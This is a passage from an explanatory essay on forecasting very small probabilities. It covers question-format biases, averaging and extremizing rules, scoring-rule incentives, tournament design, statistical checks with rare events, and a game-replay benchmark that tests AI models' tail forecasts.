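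In one experiment, Stanford students estimated the chance that a random American death had a given cause. Their average estimate for natural causes was 58% when they judged them as a single category, and 73% when the researchers added up separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%. The true shares were about 92% and 8%. Unpacking the categories in this way therefore improved the estimate for the common category, but raised the estimate for the rare one from about four times the true share to more than six times.

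Political experts do this too. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock describes having specialists work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The effect was stronger among the eclectic thinkers he called foxes, who had been the better forecasters in the rest of his research. Good forecasters may therefore still be affected by a question's format, which is a reason to be careful with the argument that superforecasters would have resisted the extinction survey's second form.

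The answer format can add to the overestimate caused by unpacking an event into separate routes. If the lowest answer a forecaster will give is 1%, her answers for ten routes to a ban add up to at least 10%, even if she thinks most of the routes are absurd.

Unpacking can still help, because a forecaster who has forgotten a real route will give too low an estimate until someone mentions it. But the total rises whether unpacking adds a forgotten route or only makes a known one more vivid. An analyst can limit the inflation from vividness by also unpacking the ways a ban could fail, such as stalled talks, a large country refusing to sign, or a legislature voting it down. In support theory, this raises s(B) and lowers the estimate.

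Researchers have also reported the reverse, an "Unlikelihood Effect", in which people who learn the low probability of every pathway to an outcome judge that outcome less likely. Here people are given the probabilities and don't have to supply them. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalysed the original experiments and found that a small subset of people who gave extremely low answers drove much of the effect. They suspected that people misread or mishandled the numbers. For instance, someone who multiplied the chances of two alternative 5% routes would get 0.25%, when the right total is close to 10%. It is therefore better to combine the probabilities in a spreadsheet than to have people do it.

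### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

Most published forecasts combine several people's answers, and for small probabilities the choice of average can matter as much as the question format. For example, five forecasters might put the probability of a ban at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%.

| Rule | Combined forecast | If the lowest answer were 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% |
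| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66% | 0% |

To get the geometric mean of odds for five answers, one converts each answer to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. This is the same as averaging the log-odds.

The mean makes sense if one of the five forecasters is right and there is no way to tell which. It is sensitive to high answers, and the 20% forecaster alone supplies over three-quarters of the total. That helps if she knows something the others don't, but it is a serious weakness if she typed a careless number.

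The geometric mean of odds treats tenfold overestimates and tenfold underestimates as equally likely. For the noisy forecaster who said 1% half the time and 0.01% the other half, it recovers the true 0.1%. Like any other average, it can't remove an error that everyone shares.

The median is accurate if about as many people err upwards as downwards, no matter how far they err. In Pinsent's view, this protects forecasts of serious risks, because a few people who write absurdly small numbers can't drag the result down. For the same reason, the median would stay at 1% even if the 20% forecaster had good evidence and moved to 90%.

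A median can also look more certain than it is. In the XPT, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median risk of extinction was only about twice the lower end. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement explained that such an interval depends on how tightly answers cluster around the median, and that rounding makes them cluster. The interval shows how well the researchers know what the typical superforecaster would say, not how well that person knows the risk.

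Zeros have to be dealt with before averaging, because a single 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero, whatever the other forecasts are. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT forecasts, leaves zeros out of all its averages. In the example, if the most sceptical of the five forecasters lowered her answer to 0%, leaving it out would raise the geometric mean of odds from 0.66% to 1.9%. Replacing the zero with a small number avoids this problem, but the result then depends on the number chosen. It is 0.42% with a floor of 0.001%, and 0.27% with a floor of 0.0001%. The best solution is to ask the forecaster whether she means "impossible" or "too small for this form", and to publish the floor used if she can't be reached.

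### Extremizing

Forecasting tournaments often adjust the combined forecast by extremizing it, which means moving it away from 50%. The usual formula is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

where p is the combined forecast and a is a number above 1. The formula multiplies the log-odds by a, so it reverses the kind of compression that has a fixed point of 50% and a slope of 1/a.

Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave the standard justification in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One reason is that random error pulls the mean towards 50%, though it doesn't do this to the median or, arguably, to the average of the log-odds. The other reason, which applies to all three ways of averaging, is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and moderates her answer accordingly, but the group knows more than any member. Suppose ten diplomats each learn that a different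 government opposes a ban, and each says 10%. Someone who had heard all ten reports would go well below 10%.

Analysts set *a* to the value that would have worked best on past questions. If most of those questions had forecasts between 10% and 90%, the value may be badly wrong for small probabilities, as the table suggests.

| Combined forecast | a = 1.2 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% | 22% | 16% |
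| 5% | 2.8% | 1.2% | 0.28% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.003% | 0.0001% |

If the average forecast is 30%, raising its odds to the power of 1.2 gives 27%, and raising them to the power of 1.5 gives 22%. It would take a great many resolved questions to tell which exponent is better. At 1%, the two exponents give probabilities that differ by a factor of four, and at 0.1% by a factor of eight.

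The formula can even move a forecast in the wrong direction. It assumes that a forecaster without evidence would say 50%, which is far too high for most bans and treaties. Suppose one kind of proposal succeeds 1% of the time, and two forecasters have independent pieces of evidence, each of which raises the chance to 5%. Someone with both pieces would say about 22%. Extremizing the shared 5% forecast with a = 1.5 instead lowers it to 1.2%, close to the 1% they would have given without evidence. It is safer not to extremize small combined forecasts unless a was estimated from questions with similarly low forecasts, and few collections contain enough of those.

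### A protocol for a rare political event

The company with the threatened product wants to know the chance that a treaty will ban the product within five years. It could ask five forecasters and follow the steps below. The numbers are invented, and the steps combine the methods above in a reasonable way, but nobody has validated the combination.

1. Write the resolution criteria, with a deadline and a named register that settles any dispute. Everyone reads the same text.
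2. Ask each forecaster, alone, for an order of magnitude and then for a number. The form accepts decimals and displays each answer in both formats, such as "0.5%, or 1 in 200". Save this first answer.
3. Ask whether the ban is more or less likely than a few events of known probability on both sides of the answer. For 0.5%, these could be three heads in a row (1 in 8), a stranger having a birthday tomorrow (about 1 in 365) and ten heads in a row (1 in 1,024). Give some forecasters a list that extends to much rarer events. If the answers follow the list, report that, because the number is then partly a product of the form.
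4. Ask for the chance that the ban first takes effect in each of the five years. One forecaster said 0.5% for the whole period but now says 0.3% for each year, which adds up to 1.5%. She looks at both figures and settles on 0.8%.
5. Only now discuss the routes to a ban, and spend as much time on the ways it could fail. Forecasters may revise, but they have to name the fact or route that they had overlooked.
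6. Combine the final answers by a rule chosen in advance, including a rule for zeros, and don't extremize. Publish the individual answers too.

Suppose the final answers are 0.05%, 0.2%, 0.8%, 1% and 6%. The median is 0.8%, the geometric mean of odds is 0.55% and the mean is 1.6%. All three are above the 0.4% at which the redesign breaks even, so the company doesn't have to settle which average is best. It should instead find out what the two forecasters below 0.4% know before it spends the $200,000.

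## What scoring rules reward at the low end

The company needs its five forecasters to research each question and then report what they believe. If it pays or ranks them by a scoring rule, the choice of rule affects both their effort and their honesty. The usual requirement is that the rule be proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating her true belief. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play".

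Some natural-looking rules fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gives the true 17% chance of rolling a six averages 0.72 points per roll. One who says 5% averages 0.80, and one who says 0% does better still. Under this rule the best report for any event with a chance below 50% is 0%, so forecasters trying to maximize their scores would report every small probability as 0%.

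### Why the Brier and log scores are proper

Call the forecaster's belief p and her report q. Under the Brier score she loses (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Her expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

She controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

Under the log score she loses −ln(q) if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The slope of her expected loss, as q changes, is

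(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

This is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it, so the loss is again lowest at q = p. Any other report adds an expected loss of

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a better expected score for reporting their true probability than for reporting any other, but it doesn't guarantee a large difference. For small probabilities, the difference can be too small to notice.

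### What a tenfold error costs

The table shows the extra expected loss from a report that is ten times too high or too low, compared with reporting the true chance.

| True chance | Report | Extra Brier loss | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.00000081 | 0.0014 |
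| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.00000081 | 0.00067 |

The expected Brier loss from an error depends only on the distance in percentage points between the forecast and the true probability, so confusing 0.1% with 1% adds 0.000081 in either direction. Saying 60% for a fair coin adds 0.01, about as much as making the tenfold error on 123 questions. If the company paid $100 per question minus $100 times the Brier score, a forecaster who corrected her 1% to an accurate 0.1% would earn less than one extra cent on average, even though the company's $200,000 decision depends on that correction. With limited time and a mixed list of questions, she would do better to work on the ones near 50%.

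Under the log score, reporting 60% for a fair coin gives an extra expected loss of 0.020, about the same as three reports of 1% for a true 0.1%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) explains that, for small errors, the extra loss is proportional to the squared error times a factor that depends on the rule. The factor is 2 at every probability for the Brier score and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score, which is 4 at 50% and about 1,000 at 0.1%. Even so, the log loss from a tenfold error shrinks about tenfold with each step down the table, so the log score also gives little reason to separate 0.01% from 0.1%.

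Under the log score, reporting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% carries about twice the expected penalty of reporting 1% when the true probability is 0.1%. *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends log-based rules for catastrophic risks because they are more sensitive at low probabilities. It also says that proper rules treat overestimates and underestimates symmetrically, which is true of the Brier score but not of the log score.

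### False certainty and caps on forecasts

A forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens has a Brier loss of 1, but a long run of good forecasts can still bring her average loss down. Under the log score her loss is infinite, so her average stays infinite however well she forecasts afterwards. MacKay's mathematics department in York switched its football prediction tournaments to log scores after 2014, and some players who gambled near the end finished with a score of minus infinity.

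Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event doesn't happen and worsens it by 2.3 if it does, a trade-off Metaculus warns its users about. A forecaster choosing between the two gets a better expected score from 0.1% only if she believes the chance is below about 0.4%.

This encourages caution, but under a proper rule a forecaster still expects her best score when she reports the probability she believes, counting every way the question could resolve Yes. If one question in 200 is wrongly resolved Yes, as in the earlier example, the best report for an event with a true probability of 0.1% is about 0.6%. Ignoring these clerical errors worsens the expected score by only 0.000025 per question under the Brier score, and by 0.006 under the log score. Careful log-scored forecasters may therefore report accurate probabilities of a Yes resolution that are too high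 as probabilities of the event.

Metaculus limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9% to keep scores finite. Its Baseline score is a rescaled log score that gives 0 for a forecast of 50%, 100 for a perfect forecast, and −897 for the worst forecast possible within those limits. Because of the lower limit, a forecast of 0.1% should be read as "0.1% or less".

A platform could instead accept any forecast and put a floor in the scoring formula. But Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaBet*, a paper on training AI models to forecast, that a log score with such a floor is not exactly proper. Suppose the formula treats any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens. A forecast of 0% then scores the same as 0.1% if the event happens and better if it doesn't. Anyone who believes the chance is below about 0.27% does best to say 0%. Metaculus avoids this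 by limiting the forecasts themselves, so someone who believes 0.01% does best to enter 0.1%.

### When evidence costs money

In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) asked which scoring rules best motivate a forecaster to form an accurate belief, rather than just report the one she has. In their model, she must state the chance that a coin will land heads. She starts out considering every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. Before answering, she can flip the coin as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. After k heads in n flips, her estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). She keeps flipping as long as the expected improvement in her score is worth the cost.

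Doubling every payment would make any rule more motivating. Neyman and colleagues therefore scale the rules so that someone who knows the coin's true chance earns 1 on average and someone who never flips earns nothing. They then calculate an incentivization index for each rule:

∫₀¹ ( x(1 − x) / R″(x) )^(1/4) dx

R(x) is the expected score of a forecaster who correctly believes the probability is x. Its curvature, R″(x), is the same quantity as MacKay's factor. Greater curvature rewards precision more and so lowers the index. When the cost per flip, c, is very small, the forecaster's average error is about 0.95 times the index times the fourth root of c.

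The best possible rule has an index of 0.253. The log score has an index of 0.260, the Brier score 0.279, and the spherical score, another common proper rule, 0.296. The average error is thus only about 7% larger under the Brier score than under the log score.

That gap looks small because the index averages over all coins, and only one coin in a hundred has a chance of heads below 1%. The difference in the tail is much larger. Neyman and colleagues show that the number of flips is approximately

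√( p(1 − p)R″(p) / 2c )

Under the log score, the p(1 − p) terms cancel, so the forecaster flips the coin the same number of times whatever its true chance of heads. Under the Brier score, the curvature is constant, so she makes fewer flips as that chance approaches 0 or 1. Compared with the log score, the Brier score leads her to make 8% more flips when the true chance is 50%, 79% fewer at 1% and 93% fewer at 0.1%.

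The approximation fails in bands next to 0 and 1, which narrow as flips get cheaper. In the band next to 0, the forecaster may stop before she sees a head. After 100 tails in a row, she believes the chance of heads is about 1%. She would see that run 37% of the time if the true chance were 1%, and 99% of the time if it were 0.01%.

The best rule also depends on which errors matter. If the aim is to avoid the largest errors in percentage points, the best rule is nearly flat near 0% and 100%, so a forecaster paid by it has little reason to distinguish 98% from 99%. That rule would be a poor choice for questions about treaties and bans.

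Neyman and colleagues compare the coin to a weather model, which a forecaster can run repeatedly from slightly different starting conditions. A forecaster can't rerun a treaty negotiation, and some evidence about it is much more informative than the rest. One call to the right ministry may teach a forecaster more than a month of reading. The percentages above therefore don't apply to political questions, though the direction of the effect probably does.

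### Measuring skill against a base rate

A forecaster with no skill can get scores that look excellent on unlikely events. The base rate judge who gave 1% to all 1,000 of her questions has an average Brier score of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. Her average Baseline score on Metaculus would be about +92, compared with a site median of +17 in November 2023.

Winkler's 1994 paper *Evaluating Probabilities* traces the problem to symmetry. Under the common rules, a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects her worst scores on questions at 50%, so an easy set of questions flatters everyone. Winkler's asymmetric rules move this worst point to a base rate, c, chosen for the question. In the quadratic version, where higher is better, the forecaster's score is

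- (c² − q²) / T if the event doesn't happen
- ((1 − c)² − (1 − q)²) / T if it does

T is c² for reports below the base rate and (1 − c)² for reports above it. A forecaster who repeats the base rate scores 0, and one who is certain and right scores 1.

With a base rate of 1%, a report of 0.1% earns 0.99 if the event doesn't happen and −179 if it does. The expected score is +0.81 if the true chance is 0.1% and −0.81 if it is 1%. The distinction between 0.1% and 1%, worth 0.000081 under the ordinary Brier score, now accounts for most of the one point available. This gives remote possibilities some weight in a tournament that also includes elections.

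Scores under this rule are volatile because a single surprise cancels about 180 successes. The rule also gives little reward for spotting a danger. A forecaster who correctly raises a 1% base rate to 5% can expect a score of only 0.0016. When base rates are low, the rule mainly rewards finding events that are even less likely than usual, but the company would rather know about events that are more likely than usual.

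Winkler tested the quadratic rule on rain and snow forecasts from the US National Weather Service, for which past weather gives an obvious base rate. For a treaty, the organiser has to choose a base rate, and the choice changes everybody's score. The organiser should also fix it in advance. MacKay warns that a skill score can stop being proper if its calculation uses a rival forecaster's score on the same events.

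MacKay describes another asymmetric rule, meant for earthquakes. The forecaster always receives 1 − q, where q is her forecast probability, and if an earthquake happens she also loses −ln(q). Raising her forecast from one in a million to one in ten reduces her fixed payment by a tenth, but it reduces her loss in an earthquake from 13.8 to 2.3. For small probabilities, the incentives are almost the same as under the log score.

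### Prizes for the winner

Proper scoring rules encourage honest forecasts when forecasters want the best expected score. Many tournaments instead reward the highest-ranked forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, for example, gave superforecaster status to the top 2%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) explains that honesty may not be the best strategy in such tournaments.

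A winner-takes-all contest can push small reported probabilities down or up, depending on what people expect their rivals to do. Suppose two people compete on a single question about whether a ban will pass, and one believes the chance is 1% while the other believes it is 0.5%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the ban passes, which she thinks has a 1% chance. If she says 0.4% instead, she wins if the ban fails, which she thinks has a 99% chance. Her rival has the same reason to undercut her. But if a thousand competitors have already said 0%, she has a better chance of winning with a high number. Joining them gives her about a 0.1% chance of winning the tie, while saying 20% gives her a 1% chance of winning outright, because she wins if the ban passes.

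Real competitors think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 college basketball contest on the data science platform Kaggle by modelling the other entries as well as the games, then looking for the submission with the best chance of a prize. MacKay says he used the opposite tactic in his department's first tournament, switching to more cautious probabilities for the last few games to protect his lead.

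Exaggeration can sometimes make the combined forecast more accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result that, in one standard model, a simple average is more accurate when forecasts are strategic than when they are honest. Exaggeration probably helps because it partly extremizes the average. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts beat simple averages and can make use of honest reports. Their reply is even stronger for small probabilities, because extremizing is so unreliable there.

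Their remedy is a lottery in which each of n forecasters starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser scores forecasts with a proper rule that runs from 0 to 1, then adds to each forecaster's chance 1/n times the difference between her score and the average score of the others. Her chance of winning is then also a proper score, so she maximises its expected value by reporting honestly. In a contest with many questions, the organiser can hold one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough independent questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win.

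Under the Brier score, a forecaster who correctly says 0.1% when her rival says 1% has a 50.004% chance of winning each lottery, and it would take about 150 million questions for her expected lead to equal its standard deviation. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, no contest that gives people an incentive to report honestly can always favour whoever is more accurate by the log score, because log-score losses have no limit. Capping forecasts limits those losses, and with a cap at 0.1%, the log score would raise her chance in each lottery to about 50.05%.

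Metaculus divides its prize money in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total Peer score, and pays nothing for a negative total. The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. With too few, a forecaster can raise her expected prize by overstating a small probability. Suppose all the forecasters believe an event has a 1% chance, and all but one report 1%. The other reports 10%, so she gains 230 points if the event happens and loses 9.5 if it doesn't. Compared with reporting 1%, this lowers her expected prize by about 8% if she has 100 points from other questions, but makes it almost six times as large if she has only 10.

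Scoring forecasters against each other also gives them an incentive to add bad forecasts under other names. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a forecaster who does this with puppet accounts to make herself look better. If her nine rivals all forecast 1%, one puppet forecasting 50% adds about 7 points to her Peer score when the event doesn't happen. Lowering her own forecast from 1% to 0.1% would add less than one point. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* void all the entries of anyone who enters more than once.

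### Early endings and AI training

A proper scoring rule can stop being proper on a question with a deadline if the platform averages scores only up to the day of resolution. A question about a ban, for example, can resolve Yes on any day but No only at the end, so an early Yes would give the opening forecasts far more weight than a No would. On a year-long question with a 1% chance spread evenly over the year, the opening forecast with the best expected score would be about 6%. Metaculus prevents this by including the days after an early resolution in the average, with a score of zero.

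Developers can introduce a similar distortion when they train AI models to forecast. In GRPO, a common training method, the model forecasts the same question several times, and training reinforces the forecasts that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. Ye and colleagues prove that, in large groups, this division changes which forecast the training favours, unless the spread is the same for every outcome. With the Brier score and forecasts close to 1%, the spread is about 99 times larger when the event happens, so dividing by it greatly reduces how much the model learns from the rare event. By their formula, training would push a model that should forecast 1% towards about 0.01%. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the model's favoured outcome was correct, so a developer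 who checked only that would miss the problem.

### Risk aversion and reputation

Proper rules also assume that forecasters value every dollar equally. An extreme case is a forecaster who has no other money and whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of her pay. The company pays her $100 minus $100 times her Brier score. If she says 1% and the event happens, she receives only $2, so she does best to say 7% when she believes 1%, and 2.2% when she believes 0.1%. For someone with ordinary savings, the distortion almost disappears at these stakes. Paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize removes it completely, since everyone prefers a higher chance of winning. The contest lottery has the same advantage.

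Reputation is harder to correct for, because no organiser controls it. A forecaster who fears being remembered for dismissing a disaster may raise her estimates under any scoring rule. Some scholars would have the rule itself penalise underestimates of catastrophic risk more heavily than overestimates. *Improving judgments of existential risk* reports their argument but rejects it, recommending that forecasts stay unbiased and that policymakers weigh the stakes afterwards. If policymakers ignore any risk below 1%, it argues, researchers should educate them rather than adjust the forecasts.

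This seems right, because the company already counts the $50 million loss when it decides whether to redesign its product, and an inflated forecast would make it count the same loss twice. *Improving judgments of existential risk* also predicts that people who think a catastrophe is imminent will overestimate the risk and deny that they are doing so strategically. This prediction would be hard to test, because people who are sincerely alarmed give the same forecasts.

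### Forecasts that nobody will live to see scored

No scoring rule can motivate a forecaster who expects to be retired or dead when the question resolves. Reciprocal scoring is meant to give her a result sooner. The organiser randomly assigns accurate forecasters to two teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The teams can learn within days how close they came, even if the question is about 2100. The organiser can also pair every long-range question with a reciprocal one.

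Reciprocal scoring rests on the hope that the best way to predict a group of careful forecasters is to work out the right answer. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if all the teams expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions that resolved. Forecasters randomly assigned to reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group.

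But teams could also match each other's forecasts without being accurate, by colluding or by making the same lazy guess. *Improving judgments of existential risk* acknowledges this problem and relies on ground rules to make such strategies impractical or unattractive. Very small probabilities create a further problem, even for honest and hard-working teams. If everyone privately believes the probability is 0.01% but expects the other team to say 1%, because people usually do, then answering 1% earns the best score. Reciprocal scoring can therefore reward people for reproducing a shared bias, including range compression. Its success on resolvable questions is weak evidence against this unless many of those questions concerned rare events.

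The XPT let researchers observe how people forecast when feedback is far away. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, International Journal of Forecasting) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change the forecasts of either the specialists or the superforecasters. The strongest proponents of AI risk gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

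Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think this pattern fits people who look for evidence that confirms their views, and who do so more freely when an embarrassing result is less likely. This is plausible, but the same forecasts could come from a consistent view of the world. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it is far more capable should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. Deliberate exaggeration would also show up mainly in the long-range forecasts.

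The overestimates of other people's forecasts help a little in choosing between these readings. A participant exaggerating on purpose would have less reason to misstate what others believed, since the organisers could check that immediately. The overestimates seem more likely to be sincere mistakes, perhaps because people assume that others find the same arguments convincing. This doesn't show that the participants' own long-range forecasts were wrong, because people can misjudge others' opinions and be right about AI.

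The lack of feedback also protects superforecasters who give a very low risk for 2100, since they are equally unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome. Questions that resolve within five or ten years would be a better test, provided both sides agree beforehand that their long-range views imply different answers.

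## How a small probability can be checked

Checking a small probability requires a great many questions, even when they resolve within a few years, because each outcome is weak evidence.

### Counting events that don't happen

If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent questions and none of the events happen, the true rate is probably below 1%, because a 1% chance on every question would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power of 300). This is an example of the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand: if an event never occurs in n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 independent questions, and that many probably do not exist on a topic such as technology bans.

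The rule gives an upper limit on the probability rather than an estimate of it. After sixty failed proposals, the limit is 5%, even if the true chance is one in a million. Drug regulators require the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make some of these side effects look more common than they are.

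*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for samples above 30, but advises first checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects and how long they followed the patients. The same checks apply to forecasts. A count of treaties based on newspaper reports may miss some or include others that never existed. If 300 questions each cover one week of the same negotiation, together they cover less than six years of it.

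Telling a true probability of 1% from one of 2% takes about 800 independent questions. The expected number of events is 8 if the probability is 1% and 16 if it is 2%. An analyst who rejects 1% when she counts 13 or more events would be wrong about 6% of the time if the true probability were 1%, and would detect the difference about 81% of the time if it were 2%. These rates are close to the usual statistical standards of 5% false alarms and 80% detection. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 8,000 questions.

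Tenfold errors are much easier to catch. If the forecaster says 1% on 300 questions when the true chance is 0.1%, there is a 74% chance that none of the events happens, and that result would be enough to cast doubt on her 1%. Range compression often produces errors of about this size, so a tournament of ordinary length could detect them if it included a few hundred separate unlikely events.

An analyst can check forecasts of different probabilities together by adding up the probabilities and comparing the total with the number of events that occurred. But the larger forecasts dominate the total. A hundred forecasts of 4% contribute four expected events, while a hundred forecasts of 0.1% contribute only 0.1, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the 0.1% forecasts by pooling them.

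### Ten questions about one treaty

These calculations assume independent questions, but platforms often ask several about the same treaty: whether it will be signed, whether a particular country will ratify it, whether it will enter into force by 2028 or by 2030. If each treaty has m questions and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the effective number of questions is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

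For events with a 1% chance, r is close to the probability that one question resolves Yes given that another about the same treaty did. The table shows the effect of r on a set of 800 questions, ten per treaty.

| Correlation | Effective number out of 800 | Questions needed to tell 1% from 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.1 | 421 | 1,520 |
| 0.5 | 145 | 4,400 |
| 1 | 80 | 8,000 |

In the last row, the ten questions about each treaty always resolve the same way, so the 800 questions amount to only 80 independent ones. If the forecaster's 1% is correct, there is still a 45% chance that no treaty succeeds, and an analyst who treated the 800 results as independent would conclude that 1% was far too high. There is also a 19% chance that two or more treaties succeed, which would give at least 20 Yes results and lead her to conclude that 1% was too low.

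The outcomes of separate treaties can also be correlated. A serious AI accident could revive a dozen stalled proposals at once, and a change of government in a large country could end them all. Formulas that adjust for this correlation are of little use because nobody knows its size in advance. A cautious analyst can count treaties or negotiations instead of questions, and check whether the conclusion depends on one eventful year.

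### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why judging forecasters only on the unlikely events that happen rewards people who always predict disaster. After the financial crisis of 2008, the press celebrated the economists who had predicted it. In 2009, an earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila, and a court later convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter because they had not warned the public. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

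The base rate judge gave 1% to each of 1,000 events, ten of which happened, whereas an alarmist says 50% every time.

| Brier score | Base rate judge | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| The ten events that happened | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| All 1,000 questions | 0.0099 | 0.25 |

The alarmist wins easily on the ten disasters, although he knows nothing about which events will happen. The log score gives the same reversal. A proper scoring rule encourages honesty only if the analyst scores every question, or at least picks the questions without looking at the outcomes.

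Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation with forecasts of a quantity. One forecaster knew everything that could be known about each outcome, and an "extremist" with the same knowledge added a large constant to every forecast. Over 10,000 outcomes, the extremist's mean squared error was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the first forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. The problem is worst when much of the outcome is unpredictable, as it usually is in politics.

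The opposite selection, looking only at the 990 events that didn't happen, rewards complacency because a forecaster who said 0% will look best. Most proposed bans fail, so a casual look back at them will tend to favour whoever dismissed them all.

Grouping questions by their stated probability avoids the dilemma because the analyst forms the groups without looking at the outcomes. For quantities, statisticians have built scoring rules that give extra weight to extreme outcomes and remain proper. Lerch and colleagues doubted that these work better than ordinary rules, but *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) found them useful when the analyst cares only about part of the range. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) offers a remedy for single-number forecasts that also compares forecasters over the full set of events.

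*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) adds two checks for forecasts of a whole range of outcomes, such as the number of countries that will ratify a treaty. They test whether outcomes exceed a high threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and whether they exceed it by as much as the forecasts imply. A forecaster can be right about how often more than 50 countries ratify, but wrong about whether the number is then closer to 55 or 150. Scores alone aren't enough to detect this error, because no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail. The checks still require enough extreme outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

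### Worlds that can be replayed

A simulated world avoids the shortage of events because researchers can rerun it many times from the same starting point. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris proposed testing top forecasters on very small probabilities in such worlds. The institute has since built one for AI models. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models about events in computer games and compared each forecast with the event's true probability, or a close estimate of it.

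The researchers' main test of rare events used Micropolis, the open-source version of the 1989 city-building game SimCity. They ran 15 of the game's cities without a mayor and paused each after 20 and after 30 game years. They then replayed the city 1,000 times from each of these 30 snapshots, using different random numbers. If a nuclear meltdown occurred in 12 of the 1,000 replays, the true chance of a meltdown from that snapshot was about 1.2%.

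The models read a report on the city's current state, its history and its past disasters. They then gave probabilities for 25 events, such as a meltdown, two or more tornadoes, or a new population record, over the next three, five, seven and ten game years. Each model answered 3,000 questions. The tail questions were the 940 in which the event occurred in at least one replay but in no more than 5% of replays.

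Lee and colleagues scored the tail questions in excess bits, the extra expected log loss from a wrong forecast. This is the same measure used in the earlier comparison of scoring rules, but with logarithms to base 2.

A perfect forecast scores 0. Other forecasts receive the following penalties for an event with a true chance of 1.5%, the average in the tail set.

| Forecast | Excess bits |
|---|---|
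| 0.1% | 0.039 |
| 1% | 0.002 |
| 5% | 0.025 |
| 15% | 0.16 |
| 30% | 0.42 |

A second test used FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. Lee and colleagues paused eight games at turn 60 and replayed each one 1,000 times from there to turn 210. They drew 300 tail questions from a much larger pool. They asked, for example, whether one civilization would capture a city from another or whether two rivals would be formally at peace.

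| | Micropolis | FreeCiv |
|---|---|---|
| Tail questions | 940 | 300 |
| Mean true chance | 1.5% | 2% |
| Mean forecasts of the 24 models | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Best model's score | 0.048 | 0.151 |
| Score for always saying 5% | 0.035 | 0.030 |
| Score for the base rate | 0.124 | 0.268 |
| Models that beat the base rate | 16 | 9 |

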